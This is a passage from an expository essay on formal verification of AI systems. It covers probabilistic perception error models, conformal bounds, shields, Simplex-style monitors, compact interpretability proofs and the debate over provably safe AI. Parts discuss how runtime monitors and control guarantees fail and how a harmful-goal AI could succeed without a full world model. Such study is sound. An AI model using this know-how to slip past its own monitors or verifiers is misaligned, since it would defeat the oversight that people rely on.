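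Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, recommend a contract for every connection between neural and symbolic components, but note that a contract isn't a guarantee by itself. The contract should cover the quality of the sensor, the conditions in which the network is reliable, and how long a report remains valid. A component should also be able to report "unknown" when those conditions don't hold, which would be a big improvement for a car that can otherwise report only "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian".

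### Measured error rates and the five-frame problem

If no strict limit on the errors holds, engineers can model the errors as probabilities. In 2023, Corina Păsăreanu and colleagues did this for TaxiNet, a network for keeping an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. In their model, they replaced the camera and the network with a table of how often the network mistook one position for another on a representative set of labelled images.

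Suppose the network is given 1,000 images taken from left of the centre, and reports "left" for 950 of them, "centre" for 40 and "right" for 10. In the model, an aircraft left of the centre then gets these reports with probabilities of 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01. The steering program responds to each report, the aircraft moves, and the process repeats at the next step. A program called a probabilistic model checker adds up the probabilities of all the ways the aircraft could leave the taxiway.

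This calculation is exact for the model, and its size doesn't depend on how many weights the network has. But the table is an estimate. More images make it more precise if they resemble what the camera will capture in use. They don't help with another assumption, that each error depends only on where the aircraft is now and not on whether the network was wrong a moment ago.

Assuming that errors are independent can greatly understate the risk. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 1% of frames, and the car stops in time if it detects the pedestrian in at least one of five frames. If the errors are independent, the chance of missing the pedestrian in all five is 0.01⁵, or 1 in 10 billion. If they are fully correlated, so that the detector misses the pedestrian either in every frame or in none, the chance is 1 in 100.

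Real errors are somewhere in between, because the causes of an error tend to last. A man in a dark coat is still wearing it in the next frame. Suppose some people are invisible to the detector in all five frames, and the remaining misses are independent. The overall rate is 1% of frames in every row of this table:

| Share of misses that come from people the detector never sees | Chance of missing all five frames |
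|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10 billion |
| One in a thousand | 1 in 100,000 |
| Half | 1 in 200 |
| All | 1 in 100 |

Even if only one miss in a thousand has a lasting cause, the danger is 100,000 times greater than it would be if errors were independent. A test on separate photographs can't reveal this, because it would find a rate of 1% in all four cases, so engineers have to test the detector on sequences. To confirm a failure rate below 1 in 10 billion with 95% confidence, they would need about 30 billion encounters with pedestrians without a failure, which isn't practical.

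If the detector's miss rate in each frame is 1%, the worst case is 1 in 100, however correlated the misses are between frames. But that rate is an average. If it was measured mostly on daytime images and the detector misses 20% of pedestrians at night, the worst case at night is 1 in 5.

### Bounds for a whole journey

Conformal prediction, a statistical method, can avoid assuming that frames are independent by treating a whole run as one observation. Suppose engineers record 99 test runs, write down the largest perception error in each, and take the 95th smallest of these numbers as their bound. If a new run comes from the same source, it is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 runs, so its largest error is within the bound with a probability of at least 95%. This holds however the errors within a run are related.

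Engineers could instead calculate a separate bound for each step and add up the risks. To keep the total risk at 5% over a run of 100 steps, each step could have a risk of only 0.05%. The engineers would need at least 1,999 runs to get any bound at all, and it would usually be very loose.

*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) divides the possible states into regions and calculates a separate bound on perception error for each. This improves on a single bound for the whole run because perception errors often depend on what the vehicle is doing. Images can blur at high speed, and laser beams can bounce away at certain angles. If a car's position error is at most 0.1 metres on straights and 0.5 metres in bends, a single bound has to allow for 0.5 metres everywhere, while regional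 bounds can use 0.1 metres on the straights. The regions share the total risk, so 5% might become 2% for one region and 3% for another. A search program chooses the region boundaries and how to split the risk.

The second half of the method is an ordinary proof, in which a verifier uses the equations of motion to calculate every state the vehicle could reach if each perception error stays within the bound for its region. If none of these states is dangerous, the vehicle is safe for the whole run with a probability of at least 95%. Tight bounds are especially valuable early in the run, because errors accumulate as the calculation continues. When the set of reachable states spreads over two regions, the verifier has to follow both possibilities, so the team merges similar sets. Merging makes the result a little less precise but keeps the number of cases manageable.

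The team tested the method on a simulated car that has to climb out of a valley, using images to estimate its position, and on a one-tenth-scale racing car with a laser scanner. In both tests, the method predicted a much smaller range of possible positions than an earlier method with bounds that vary over time. An earlier version of the work, *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025), included only the valley test.

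Of all these methods, I find this one the clearest about which parts of its guarantee rest on statistics and which on proof. The guarantee has three limits. First, the new run has to come from the same source as the test runs, with the same controller, since a different controller might take the car into states that were rare in the tests. Second, the 95% is an average over all runs, so if 4% of runs take place in fog, every one of those could fail without contradicting the guarantee. Third, bounding a small risk takes a lot of data. To bound the risk at one in a million, engineers need at least 999,999 test runs, and even then they would have to use the largest error that occurred in any of them.

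### How a shield works

A shield checks each action as the system runs, so nobody has to analyse the network that proposes the actions. Mohammed Alshiekh, Roderick Bloem and colleagues described shields for learned policies in 2018. To compute a shield, engineers need a model of the environment and a specification of what must never happen.

Suppose a car is some number of cells from a person standing still. Its speed is 0, 1, 2 or 3 cells per step. At each step the policy can raise the speed by one, lower it by one or leave it unchanged, and the car then moves the number of cells given by the new speed. The car must never reach the person's cell.

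The computation starts with all states in which the car hasn't reached the person. It then deletes every state in which all possible actions lead to a collision or to a deleted state, and repeats this until nothing changes. Here, two rounds are enough:

| Speed | Smallest distance at the start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
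| 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

At speed 3 and distance 3, for example, the car hasn't hit the person yet. If it brakes, it slows to speed 2 and moves two cells, which leaves it at distance 1. If it brakes again, it moves one more cell and hits the person.

The shield allows only actions that lead to one of the remaining states. If the policy proposes to speed up at distance 6 with speed 2, the action would put the car at distance 3 with speed 3. The table requires a distance of 4 at that speed, so the shield blocks the action. Keeping the same speed leads to distance 4 with speed 2, which the shield allows. A car that starts in one of the remaining states will never hit the person, however bad its policy is.

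This guarantee depends on the model of the environment. If the person can move one cell towards the car at each step, the computation eventually deletes every state, because the person could walk into a parked car. The engineers would have to weaken the specification, perhaps to "the car must not be moving when it touches anybody". Proposals to guarantee the safety of much more advanced AI also need a model of the environment, which would have to be vastly larger.

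### How false symbols defeat a shield

The guarantee also depends on the symbols being accurate. Suppose the car is at distance 6 with speed 2, as before, but the network reports a distance of 8. Speeding up appears to leave the car at distance 5, so the shield allows it. The car actually ends up at distance 3 with speed 3, where it can't avoid hitting the person even if every later report is accurate. If the network misses the person altogether, the shield doesn't block anything.

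A shield can allow for errors of a known size. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (Alglave and Cousot, 2026) gives the general rule that a guard is sound only if every action it accepts would be acceptable in all states of the world that fit the observation. If the network can overstate distances by up to 2, a reported distance of 8 could be a real distance of 6, so the shield has to block any action that would be unacceptable at 6. Bounds from conformal prediction are well suited to this use.

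The same rule shows why missed pedestrians are much worse than inaccurate distances. If the network can miss a person at any distance, somebody could be standing directly in front of the car when it reports "no pedestrian". A sound guard would then never let the car move. Alglave and Cousot prove that a guard can accept exactly the acceptable actions only if no two worlds that look the same to it require opposite decisions. A car with an imperfect detector can therefore drive only if its guard accepts some risk, and the size of that risk has to be measured.

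A symbol can also become false after the network produces it but before the system uses it. Alglave and Cousot describe an AI agent that checks a passport application and records that it is ready. The applicant then edits a required field, but the record of the successful check remains. A self-driving car has the same problem if it acts on a half-second-old report that the road is clear.

### Monitors and safe fallbacks

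Engineers can address many of these problems without proving that the network never fails, if they can detect when it is likely to fail and do something safe instead. Zheng and colleagues recommend an established design called Simplex, in which a learned controller normally drives the car, a monitor checks for danger or violated assumptions, and a simpler, verified controller takes over when the monitor raises an alarm. The monitor might check whether the camera image is much darker than the test images, or whether the camera and the radar disagree. Păsăreanu and colleagues added checks of this kind to TaxiNet, based on an analysis of the network itself.

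A monitor replaces the missing premise with one that is easier to establish. The safety argument still holds if the network misses a pedestrian, as long as the monitor raises an alarm in time and the fallback is safe. When failures have an obvious cause, such as fog, a dirty lens or a broken camera, engineers can test this premise thoroughly, and I think a monitor is usually the best protection available.

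The monitor works much less well when nothing looks unusual. On a clear night, with a clean lens, the network may report an empty road with high confidence because it doesn't recognise the man in the dark coat. A monitor that could recognise him would be a better pedestrian detector, and it would need its own evidence that it doesn't miss people. Like the stop-sign detector, it could also fail on the same inputs as the network.

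A more sensitive monitor also raises more false alarms. If it raises one in every 1,000 frames and the camera records ten frames per second, the car will stop for no reason about every 100 seconds, which endangers the drivers behind it.

The system also needs a safe fallback to switch to. Taxiing is a favourable case because an aircraft moving at 5 metres per second can nearly always stop safely. An aircraft that has just taken off can't stop. A car in the fast lane of a motorway can stop, but another car may hit it from behind. It could move to the hard shoulder instead, but only if it can tell that nobody is standing there, and it may have raised the alarm because its cameras failed.

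A late alarm can also leave the car with no safe action. In the shield example, a car at speed 3 can still stop at distance 4 but not at distance 3, so if the alarm comes one cell too late, the car can't stop in time. Engineers can use the shield's table to work out how early the monitor has to react, or how slowly the car has to drive, so that a safe action is always available. If they can't ensure this, they have to compare the risks of the remaining actions, which again requires estimates of how often the perception is wrong.

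The fallback at Thule in 1960 was a meeting of people who had time to doubt the radar, and waiting turned out to be right. But if the missiles had been real, waiting could have been disastrous, so neither waiting nor launching was safe in every situation that fitted the radar signals. Smith didn't think that better proofs would solve this, or that people would do better than computers if they had to decide within seconds. He suggested negotiating treaties to slow the weapons systems down.

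## Whether proofs about a network can explain it

Neither a proof of robustness nor a log of symbols and rules shows how a network arrives at its answers. Marra and colleagues suggest investigating the neural computation by finding the parts of the network that perform it or by training a simpler replacement. In the first approach, called mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to reconstruct the network's steps from its weights and activity. These reconstructions often depend on a researcher's judgement, so several teams have tried to support them with proofs.

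### A proof that uses the mechanism

Knowing how a network works should reduce the calculation needed to prove that it works. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using 151 small transformers they had trained to report the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the models are right for 99.92% of all possible inputs.

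Each model has one attention head, which takes a weighted average of information about the four numbers. The team found that the head gives far more weight to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to into the answer. When a number goes up by one, its weight is multiplied by about 3.4. For the input 10, 12, 7, 5, 12 therefore gets about 92% of the weight, and the model answers 12.

To turn this hypothesis into a proof, the team writes a program that calculates a number b from a model's weights. They add a mathematical argument that b never exceeds the model's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. Running the program on a particular model completes the proof, and the team measures the proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the run. The guarantee holds even if the hypothesis is wrong, though b may then be too low to be useful.

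The simplest program tries all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 inputs. This gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the network, but each additional number in the input multiplies the inputs to try by 64.

A shorter proof uses the fact that the head takes a weighted average. In the input 10, 12, 7, 5, both the 10 and the 7 could keep the model from outputting 12. Because the head averages their effects, together they can't do more harm than the worse of the two would do in both positions. So if the model is right for 10, 12, 10, 5 and for 7, 12, 7, 5, and for the other inputs made from these numbers in the same way, it must also be right for 10, 12, 7, 5. The program therefore has to check only inputs with at most three different numbers.

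Still shorter proofs use the finding that the head favours larger numbers, which lets the program treat many small numbers as one group.

| What the program uses | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (it tries every input) | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| The head takes a weighted average | 34 million | 95.3% |
| The head also favours larger numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |

The guarantee falls because the program has to use the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out. Some of the loss also comes from the proof technique. Without one trick for adding two quantities that vary together, a proof of about the same length guarantees only 34.9%, because bounding them separately is too loose, as it was with x − x.

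The team tried 102 proof strategies on the 151 models. Shorter proofs gave looser bounds, and proofs that used more of the explanation tended to be shorter. The team measured how much a strategy leaves unexplained by counting the numbers still needed to describe the model if the explanation were right. Brute force leaves about a billion, and the other strategies in the main comparison leave between 4,000 and 16,000. Among proofs of the same type, bounds were tighter for models whose attention fitted the explanation more closely. This is the best sign that the bound measures the explanation and not just the skill of whoever wrote the proof.

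The evidence comes from single-layer networks on a toy task. Gross and colleagues couldn't find a much shorter proof for the copying step, apparently because they don't know how the weights implement it. They also say the proofs led to no qualitatively new insights.

### Why small errors add up

No explanation fits a trained network exactly, and the parts it fails to capture look like noise. Suppose 1,000 components each shift a score by 0.01 up or down, and the correct answer leads by 1. If the directions are unrelated, the total shift is typically about 0.3, and the correct answer still leads. But without information about the directions, a proof must cover the case where all the shifts go the same way, for a total of 10.

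Gross and colleagues found this problem even in their tiny models. The table of attention scores is a product of several matrices, and a simple approximation of the whole table has a small error. But when they approximated each matrix separately and assumed the worst-case combination of errors, the error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel.

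The error bound grows with depth because each layer can amplify the errors it receives. If every layer can triple an error and adds 0.01 of its own, the bound after five layers is 0.01 × (1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81) = 1.21.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) uses a calculation of this kind to try to automate compact proofs, which researchers had previously written by hand for every model and task. A crosscoder is an auxiliary network that describes the activity in many layers with one shared list of features. The experiments used a 33-million-weight language model that writes children's stories. The bounds are useful for a single layer of neurons but too loose to guarantee anything about the full model.

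Part of the error arises when several features act on the same neuron. Penalising this during training makes the crosscoder much easier to use in a proof. With only the strongest feature kept at each neuron, the penalised version retains about 60% of the layer's performance, compared with 10% for a standard crosscoder.

Gross and colleagues suggest that researchers might have to give up worst-case proofs and estimate typical behavior instead. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that funded their project, has since worked on such estimates. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) presents a way to estimate the average output of an MLP, a plain network of neurons in layers, from its weights without running it on samples. So far the method works for wide, untrained networks with random weights, and it gives an estimate rather than the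 guarantee that a compact proof would provide.

### Proofs as a test of rival explanations

Compact proofs have been more useful for finding gaps in explanations that seemed complete. One popular test case is a network that adds numbers as if on a clock with 59 hours, where 40 + 30 = 11. Earlier researchers had described the inputs and outputs of the network's main layer but treated the layer itself as a black box.

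In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) found that this layer approximates the area under a curve, with each neuron contributing one rectangle. For inputs a and b and a possible answer c, the area is proportional to cos(k(a + b − c)), where k is one of a few frequencies the network has learned. The cosine is largest when c is the right sum. This explanation let the team bound the layer's error without trying every pair of inputs. For one model, the bounds were between 48% and 70% of the average area, while the actual errors were 3% to 5%. The team attributes this gap to their incomplete understanding of how the rectangles' errors cancel.

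A harder test involves networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. There are 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 pairs. Two earlier teams had published different explanations of such networks. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, proposed an explanation that combines those two, and tested explanations by turning them into proofs.

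Their method first constructs an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. Because of the symmetries in the explanation, running this network once gives the right answer's lead for every pair. The program then bounds how far the real network can differ from the idealised one. If the right answer leads by 5 points in the idealised network and the difference can reduce that lead by at most 3, the real network must also be right.

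The new explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 trained networks, in about a third of the time brute force needs. For roughly half of the networks, it guaranteed nothing. The team examined these failures and found that many of the networks did not match the explanation, for instance because they lacked some of the neurons it requires. One of the older explanations guaranteed no accuracy above 0% for any of the 100 networks.

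A common alternative to proof is to alter a network's internal activity and see whether its output changes as it should if the explanation is right. Such tests had produced no evidence against the older explanation. But when Wu and colleagues repeated them on a network to which that explanation can't apply, the results again seemed to support it. A tight bound is therefore much stronger evidence for an explanation than these tests. Wu and colleagues warn, however, that a poor bound is only weak evidence against an explanation, because the person who turned it into a proof may have made needlessly pessimistic assumptions.

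### Circuits with guarantees

A circuit is a part of a network that researchers believe is responsible for some behaviour. They normally test a circuit by fixing everything outside it, for instance at zero, and checking on sample inputs that the output barely changes. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) instead feed the same input to the whole network and to a copy of the circuit, and use α,β-CROWN to prove that the two outputs stay within a set tolerance for all small changes to the given images. Their search starts with the whole network and removes a component whenever the proof still succeeds without it.

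Circuits from the ordinary method stayed within the tolerance in 9.5% to 46.5% of cases, depending on the dataset. The certified circuits always did, by construction, and were only slightly larger. On small colour pictures in ten classes, they averaged 19 filters (groups of neurons that detect one pattern), compared with 16 for the ordinary circuits. The certified search took about 50 minutes, while the ordinary method took a quarter of a second.

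The team also proves when a circuit has no unnecessary components. If one component adds 5 to a score and another subtracts 5, removing either one alone changes the score, but removing both doesn't. A search that tests one component at a time would therefore keep the unnecessary pair. The team shows that this can't happen if the proof also covers every value that the components outside the circuit might take, provided those values meet certain conditions.

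A certified circuit gives engineers less to inspect, but they still have to work out what the 19 filters detect. The experiments also covered only small vision networks.

### Which features settle a decision

Formal methods can also explain a single decision by finding a minimal set of input features whose values fix the output, whatever values the other features take. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva developed this approach for neural networks in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (2018).

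Suppose the shop decides on refunds with a tiny network. Its inputs are u (unused), d (defective) and r (receipt), each 1 for yes and 0 for no, and it grants a refund if

u + d + 2r − 2.5 > 0.

A customer returns an unused, defective kettle with a receipt. The score is 1.5, so the network grants the refund. To explain this, a program frees one feature at a time:

- If d can be anything, the score is 0.5 or 1.5. The refund is certain either way, so the explanation doesn't need d.
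- If u can also be anything, the score can fall to −0.5, so u has to stay.
- If r can be anything instead, the score can fall to −1.5, so r has to stay too.

The explanation is "unused, with a receipt". If the program had freed u first, it would have found "defective, with a receipt", which is equally minimal. For a kettle without a receipt, the score is at most −0.5, so "no receipt" is enough to explain the refusal. The customer can use this explanation because she understands the feature and may be able to find the receipt.

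In a real network, each of these steps requires a query to a verifier. *VeriX* (2022) applies the idea to images, letting the pixels outside the explanation change only by a limited amount. Testing pixels one by one takes up to 1,024 queries for a 32-by-32-pixel image, or about 34 minutes at two seconds each. A 12-megapixel photograph would take about nine months, even if the queries were no harder. Its successor VeriX+, described in *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024), finds smaller explanations in less time, but every such method is limited to networks its verifier can handle. These methods are practical for small image classifiers and networks with a few dozen inputs, but are still far from handling large language models.

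A proved set of pixels probably doesn't help a person much. Unlike the receipt, 200 scattered pixels have no name, and a different search order may produce a different 200. The proof also considers only changes within a limit. If the network is robust to changes that small in all the pixels at once, no pixel has to stay fixed, so the minimal set is empty. An empty set shows that the decision is stable but gives no reason for it.

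Such sets are better at exposing a bad reason. If a car brakes for a pedestrian and the minimal set contains only pixels from a lamp post, the permitted changes to the pedestrian's pixels can't affect the decision. VeriX+ also uses its explanations to detect inputs that the network has probably misclassified or that differ from the network's training data. But *VeriX* expresses only a hope that its explanations will help people interpret models.

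### Replacing the network with a program

Engineers can also train a simpler model to copy a network's choices, then run that model instead. In 2018, Osbert Bastani, Yewen Pu and Armando Solar-Lezama did this with a method called VIPER, which trains a decision tree. A decision tree is a series of questions such as "is the pole leaning right?", and each answer leads to another question or to an action. The tree controls the system for a while, the network labels each situation with the action it would have taken, and the tree learns from these labels. Situations in which a wrong action would do more harm get more weight in training. One tree provably never loses a toy version of the video game Pong, and another provably keeps a pole balanced on a cart. Both did as well as the networks they had learned from.

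Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, recover Python programs from recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time and update an internal state. Suppose such a network outputs whether the number of 1s so far is odd. Its state is a list of decimal numbers, but the states it reaches may cluster around two points, one for "even" and one for "odd". Their method, MIPS, gives the clusters whole-number labels and searches for a formula that predicts the next label. Here the formula would be "switch if the new item is 1".

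MIPS solved 32 of 62 simple tasks, and GPT-4, which wrote programs without a network to analyse, solved 30. MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 couldn't, so together they solved 43. Current language models are much stronger than GPT-4, so MIPS may no longer add as much. It still has the advantage of not depending on code written by people.

In both cases, a proof about the program is enough if engineers run the program itself. They then used the network only to produce the program, and the network's mistakes matter only if the program copied them and the specification misses them. If engineers keep running the network and use the program to explain it, they must also prove that the two agree. Otherwise, the tree might provably never lose while the network loses in a situation where they differ.

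Researchers often explain a language model by using an approximate replacement whose features people can label. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, show how misleading this can be. In their example, a safety auditor sees features about cultivating a pathogen and blocks a request. When the request is slightly reworded, the strongest features concern workplace culture, and the auditor allows it.

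They also use a verifier to bound the difference between the replacement and the part of the model it replaces. In GPT-2, this gap grows in later layers, until they doubt that the features can still be interpreted meaningfully. Loose bounds from the verifier aren't the only cause, because a direct search for bad cases also finds larger gaps there. Retraining the replacement for one layer reduced the proved bound by about 90%. Even then, only two or three of the 20 strongest features provably stayed in the top 20 when words could be swapped for synonyms. Part of the reason may be that GPT-2 is itself sensitive to wording, since its next-word prediction changed for 21% of the mildest paraphrases. These proofs also treat each layer separately, because the verifiers can't yet handle the whole model.

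### Whether a short proof shows understanding

Gross and colleagues use proof length and tightness to grade explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) interprets these as measures of simplicity and accuracy, which trade off against each other. This improves on asking researchers whether an explanation seems right, as the networks that rearrange five objects show.

However, a short proof may depend on quantities that nobody can interpret. In the models that find the largest of four numbers, a standard matrix calculation extracts the main pattern in the attention scores, which the team recognised as the size of the number. If they had labelled it G0034 without interpreting it, the program would have performed the same operations and proved the same bound. In a larger network, the best proof might use thousands of such patterns.

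The team's measure of length strengthens this objection. They count only the arithmetic operations and ignore the mathematical argument because it is so much shorter. But the argument is the part people read, and nobody will follow two million operations. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026), which also treats shorter explanations as better, concedes that standard measures of complexity assume unlimited computing power and so model people poorly.

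Proof length therefore works best as a check on an explanation that people already understand, because it shows what they have left out. If a crosscoder or a solver produced the explanation, someone still has to test whether people can use it, for instance by asking them to predict the network's outputs on new inputs.

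## Whether verification can guarantee safe behaviour in the world

Most proofs about AI so far concern small cases, such as a network with five inputs or an aircraft on a simulated runway. Some researchers hope to go much further and prove that a very powerful AI system, perhaps one more intelligent than any person, will not cause serious harm.

### A model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out the fullest version of this plan. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks the AI's output or policy against both.

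Suppose an AI decides how much chlorine a waterworks adds to a town's supply. According to the world model, between 20% and 60% of the chlorine disappears on the way to the taps, depending on the pipes and the weather. The specification requires between 0.2 and 4 milligrams per litre at every tap. A dose of d leaves between 0.4d and 0.8d, so the verifier can approve any dose from 0.5 to 5 milligrams per litre. The verifier only has to check the dose, so the AI can be a network that nobody understands.

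This is why the plan doesn't depend on verifying huge networks directly. Dalrymple and colleagues also expect that a model of the world will often be simpler than a policy for acting in it, just as the rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess well.

They grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The table gives three levels from each scale:

| Component | A low level | A middle level | The top level |
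|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0 to 5) | 1: a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | 3: models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | 5: no model, because the specification covers all possible worlds |
| Specification (0 to 7) | 2: ordinary language, which an AI interprets | 4: logic that uses neural networks to recognise human concepts | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
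| Verifier (0 to 10) | 1: improvised tests | 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran for ever | 10: a sound limit on the risk, with a proof short enough for people to read |

A strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or higher. At level 9, the verifier gives a sound upper limit on the probability of failure. That limit can be zero or higher, so a system can be "guaranteed safe" and still carry some risk. The waterworks might get a limit of one unsafe day in 10,000, and society would have to decide whether that is acceptable.

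In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) call proof the only path to controllable AI of human-level generality. They want AI to write proof-carrying code, which comes with a proof that it meets its specification. Processors would not run code without such a proof, and drones and DNA-synthesis machines would not operate without a proof of safety.

A guarantee about the world needs five premises:

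1. The world model covers what will really happen.
2. The specification rules out the harms people care about.
3. The verifier can complete the proof, and the proof is right.
4. The system in use is the one the proof describes.
5. People use the verified system and not a more convenient unverified one.

### Whether anyone can model enough of the world

Engineers can model chlorine in pipes quite well, but nobody has a comparable model of a human body. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a bacterium with a stripped-down genome, and a human body has tens of trillions of much more complicated cells. Even perfect equations wouldn't be enough, because a prediction also needs the body's starting state. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that physics alone cannot supply, and they want to infer such facts from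 data with cautious margins for error.

*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes a more basic worry from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, that a safety proof based on current physics might lose its relevance when physicists revise their theories. This seems the weaker objection. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that current theories are probably completely accurate in certain domains, and that effects such as quantum gravity appear irrelevant to today's AI. The problem is using those theories to model a body or a city.

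Their main reply is that a world model can be imprecise where knowledge is poor. It can list everything a person might do instead of predicting what they will do, and the verifier then has to show that the system is safe in every case. The chlorine model does the same with its range of 20% to 60%.

However, a vaguer assumption narrows the choice of acceptable doses. If the engineers widen the range to between 0% and 95%, a dose of d leaves between 0.05d and d. Only a dose of exactly 4 milligrams per litre is then acceptable, and if they widen the range any further, no dose is. Similarly, a shield that must allow for a pedestrian doing anything may have few or no acceptable actions.

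The model can also include the chance that it is wrong. If that chance is at most ε at each step, a policy that is provably safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. At one dose an hour, a year has 8,760 steps. The lower bound for the year is about 99.1% if ε is one in a million, but only about 42% if ε is one in 10,000. Engineers have to estimate ε from observations, so the strength of the guarantee depends on that estimate.

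Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used tool for testing software, argues in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that someone still has to show that the world model matches the world, and that their time would be better spent working directly on what could go wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world and that a world model at least states them openly. That is a good reason to write the model down, since outsiders can then challenge it, but it doesn't show that the model is accurate.

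Another, less convincing argument for such guarantees is that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, the world must be predictable enough to model. But an AI pursuing a harmful goal needs only one plan that works and can correct it along the way, so it can succeed without a complete model of the world. A verifier has to show that every plan it approves is safe before anyone acts on it.

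### Safe DNA and forbidden DNA

The two sides argue most about the example of DNA synthesis, partly because they have different specifications in mind. Under Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal, an AI that designs biochemicals would refuse any design that isn't provably safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds says this would require something "like a thousand years of progress in microbiology", since scientists don't even know what all the DNA in humans does.

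Dalrymple and colleagues also mention a much easier target, a machine that provably cannot make certain pathogens. If those pathogens are defined by a list of sequences, the machine's software only has to compare each requested sequence with the list. Engineers could prove, without modelling the human body, that the software never accepts a match. The proof wouldn't cover a dangerous sequence missing from the list.

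The same paper also proposes an AI that verifies, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful use stays below a set limit. This is the harder version that critics describe, and it needs a model of how molecules cause disease, but it would be unfair to dismiss the whole plan because of it.

In computer security, too, a property of one system is easier to specify than its effects on other systems. Tegmark and Omohundro say it is quite easy to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. "This program will never damage any other computer on the internet" is much harder to specify, because a harmless-looking request may trigger an unknown fault in somebody else's server. The specification would need to describe that server, including the fault.

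Even a specification that is easy to write can leave out an important requirement. Tegmark and Omohundro repeat the story that for 15 years the code protecting US nuclear missiles from unauthorised launch was 00000000. Even a perfectly verified lock would have opened for anyone who guessed that code.

Dalrymple and colleagues point out that most approaches to AI safety need a formal statement of what the AI should do, so theirs is not the only one with this difficulty. They also expect AI to help, for example by finding cases where two candidate specifications conflict, such as the unused kettle the manager asked about.

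### What the proofs of 2026 settle

Hatfield-Dodds says that even a small language model, with a few billion weights, is far too large for formal tools, and the results of the verifier competition support his claim. But the plan can avoid this problem by checking what the network produces, as Lean does. Its success then depends mainly on whether AI can write proofs efficiently enough.

Tegmark and Omohundro predicted in 2023 that AI would soon do most of the work of proving code correct, which had taken people "gargantuan effort" for systems such as seL4. They have turned out to be largely right. Claude has since proved Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean and helped with the crash proofs for open-source libraries.

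Their claim that even the most powerful AI can't fake safety by proving an incorrect theorem needs correcting. It is true of valid proofs, but people rely on programs to check proofs, and two of those programs accepted the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture.

The year also produced much less evidence about the other premises. The verified compression program had flaws that its theorem did not cover, and many of CLEVER's specifications were faulty. Neither Fermat's Last Theorem nor the Riemann Hypothesis requires a world model. The proofs of 2026 therefore support the plan for software, where the "world" is largely other code, but barely change the argument about bodies and cities.

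The proofs also came from a different kind of AI than Dalrymple and colleagues had proposed. To produce proofs safely, they suggested an AI that learns only mathematics and computer science and interacts only with a theorem prover, so that it would know little about the outside world. Claude, which wrote the year's most famous proofs, is a general-purpose model.

### The right machine and the right price

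A proof about a DNA-synthesis machine is a file that a buyer can check in minutes. It is much harder to check that the physical machine matches the proof's description, with no hidden circuit or manufacturing fault. If the system runs on another company's servers, the buyer can't inspect it at all.

In *Safeguarded AI*, the plan for a British research programme on guarantees of safe behaviour, Ammann writes that people who didn't produce a proof need good reason to trust that it concerns the system in question. She treats this as an open problem. Tegmark and Omohundro rely on secure hardware that checks proofs before it acts, and Dalrymple and colleagues add devices that erase their secret keys if somebody tampers with them. Such devices would reduce the need for inspections, but the buyer would still have to trust whoever made them.

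Whether anyone uses verified systems may depend on how much capability they give up. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that most powerful verified systems won't be neural networks, because networks are too messy to verify. Instead, they expect AI to discover useful methods that ordinary programs then carry out. Hatfield-Dodds thinks such programs won't match machine learning at the things it does best. So far he seems to be right, since researchers have extracted verified programs from networks only for simple tasks, and nobody has a program that converses like a language model and that people can check by hand.

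He also doubts that people would be content with tools. If a tool can answer "What is the best action now?", somebody can turn it into an agent by asking the question in a loop and connecting the answers to a robot.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that most of the cost comes at the start. Once good specifications and methods exist, developers could verify each new system much more cheaply, whereas they have to pay for thorough testing every time. This argument may persuade a company that sells one kind of product for years, but it doesn't stop a competitor from selling an unverified system. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore want a global rule requiring powerful hardware to reject code without a proof.

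### Fetzer's argument about physical machines

The philosopher James Fetzer raised a more general objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). His argument has four steps:

1. A proof shows only what follows from definitions and axioms.
2. An abstract machine does whatever its definition says, so a proof can settle how a program behaves on it.
3. A physical computer behaves as its materials and circuits cause it to behave, and people can learn about that only by observation.
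4. People who use programs care about what physical computers do.

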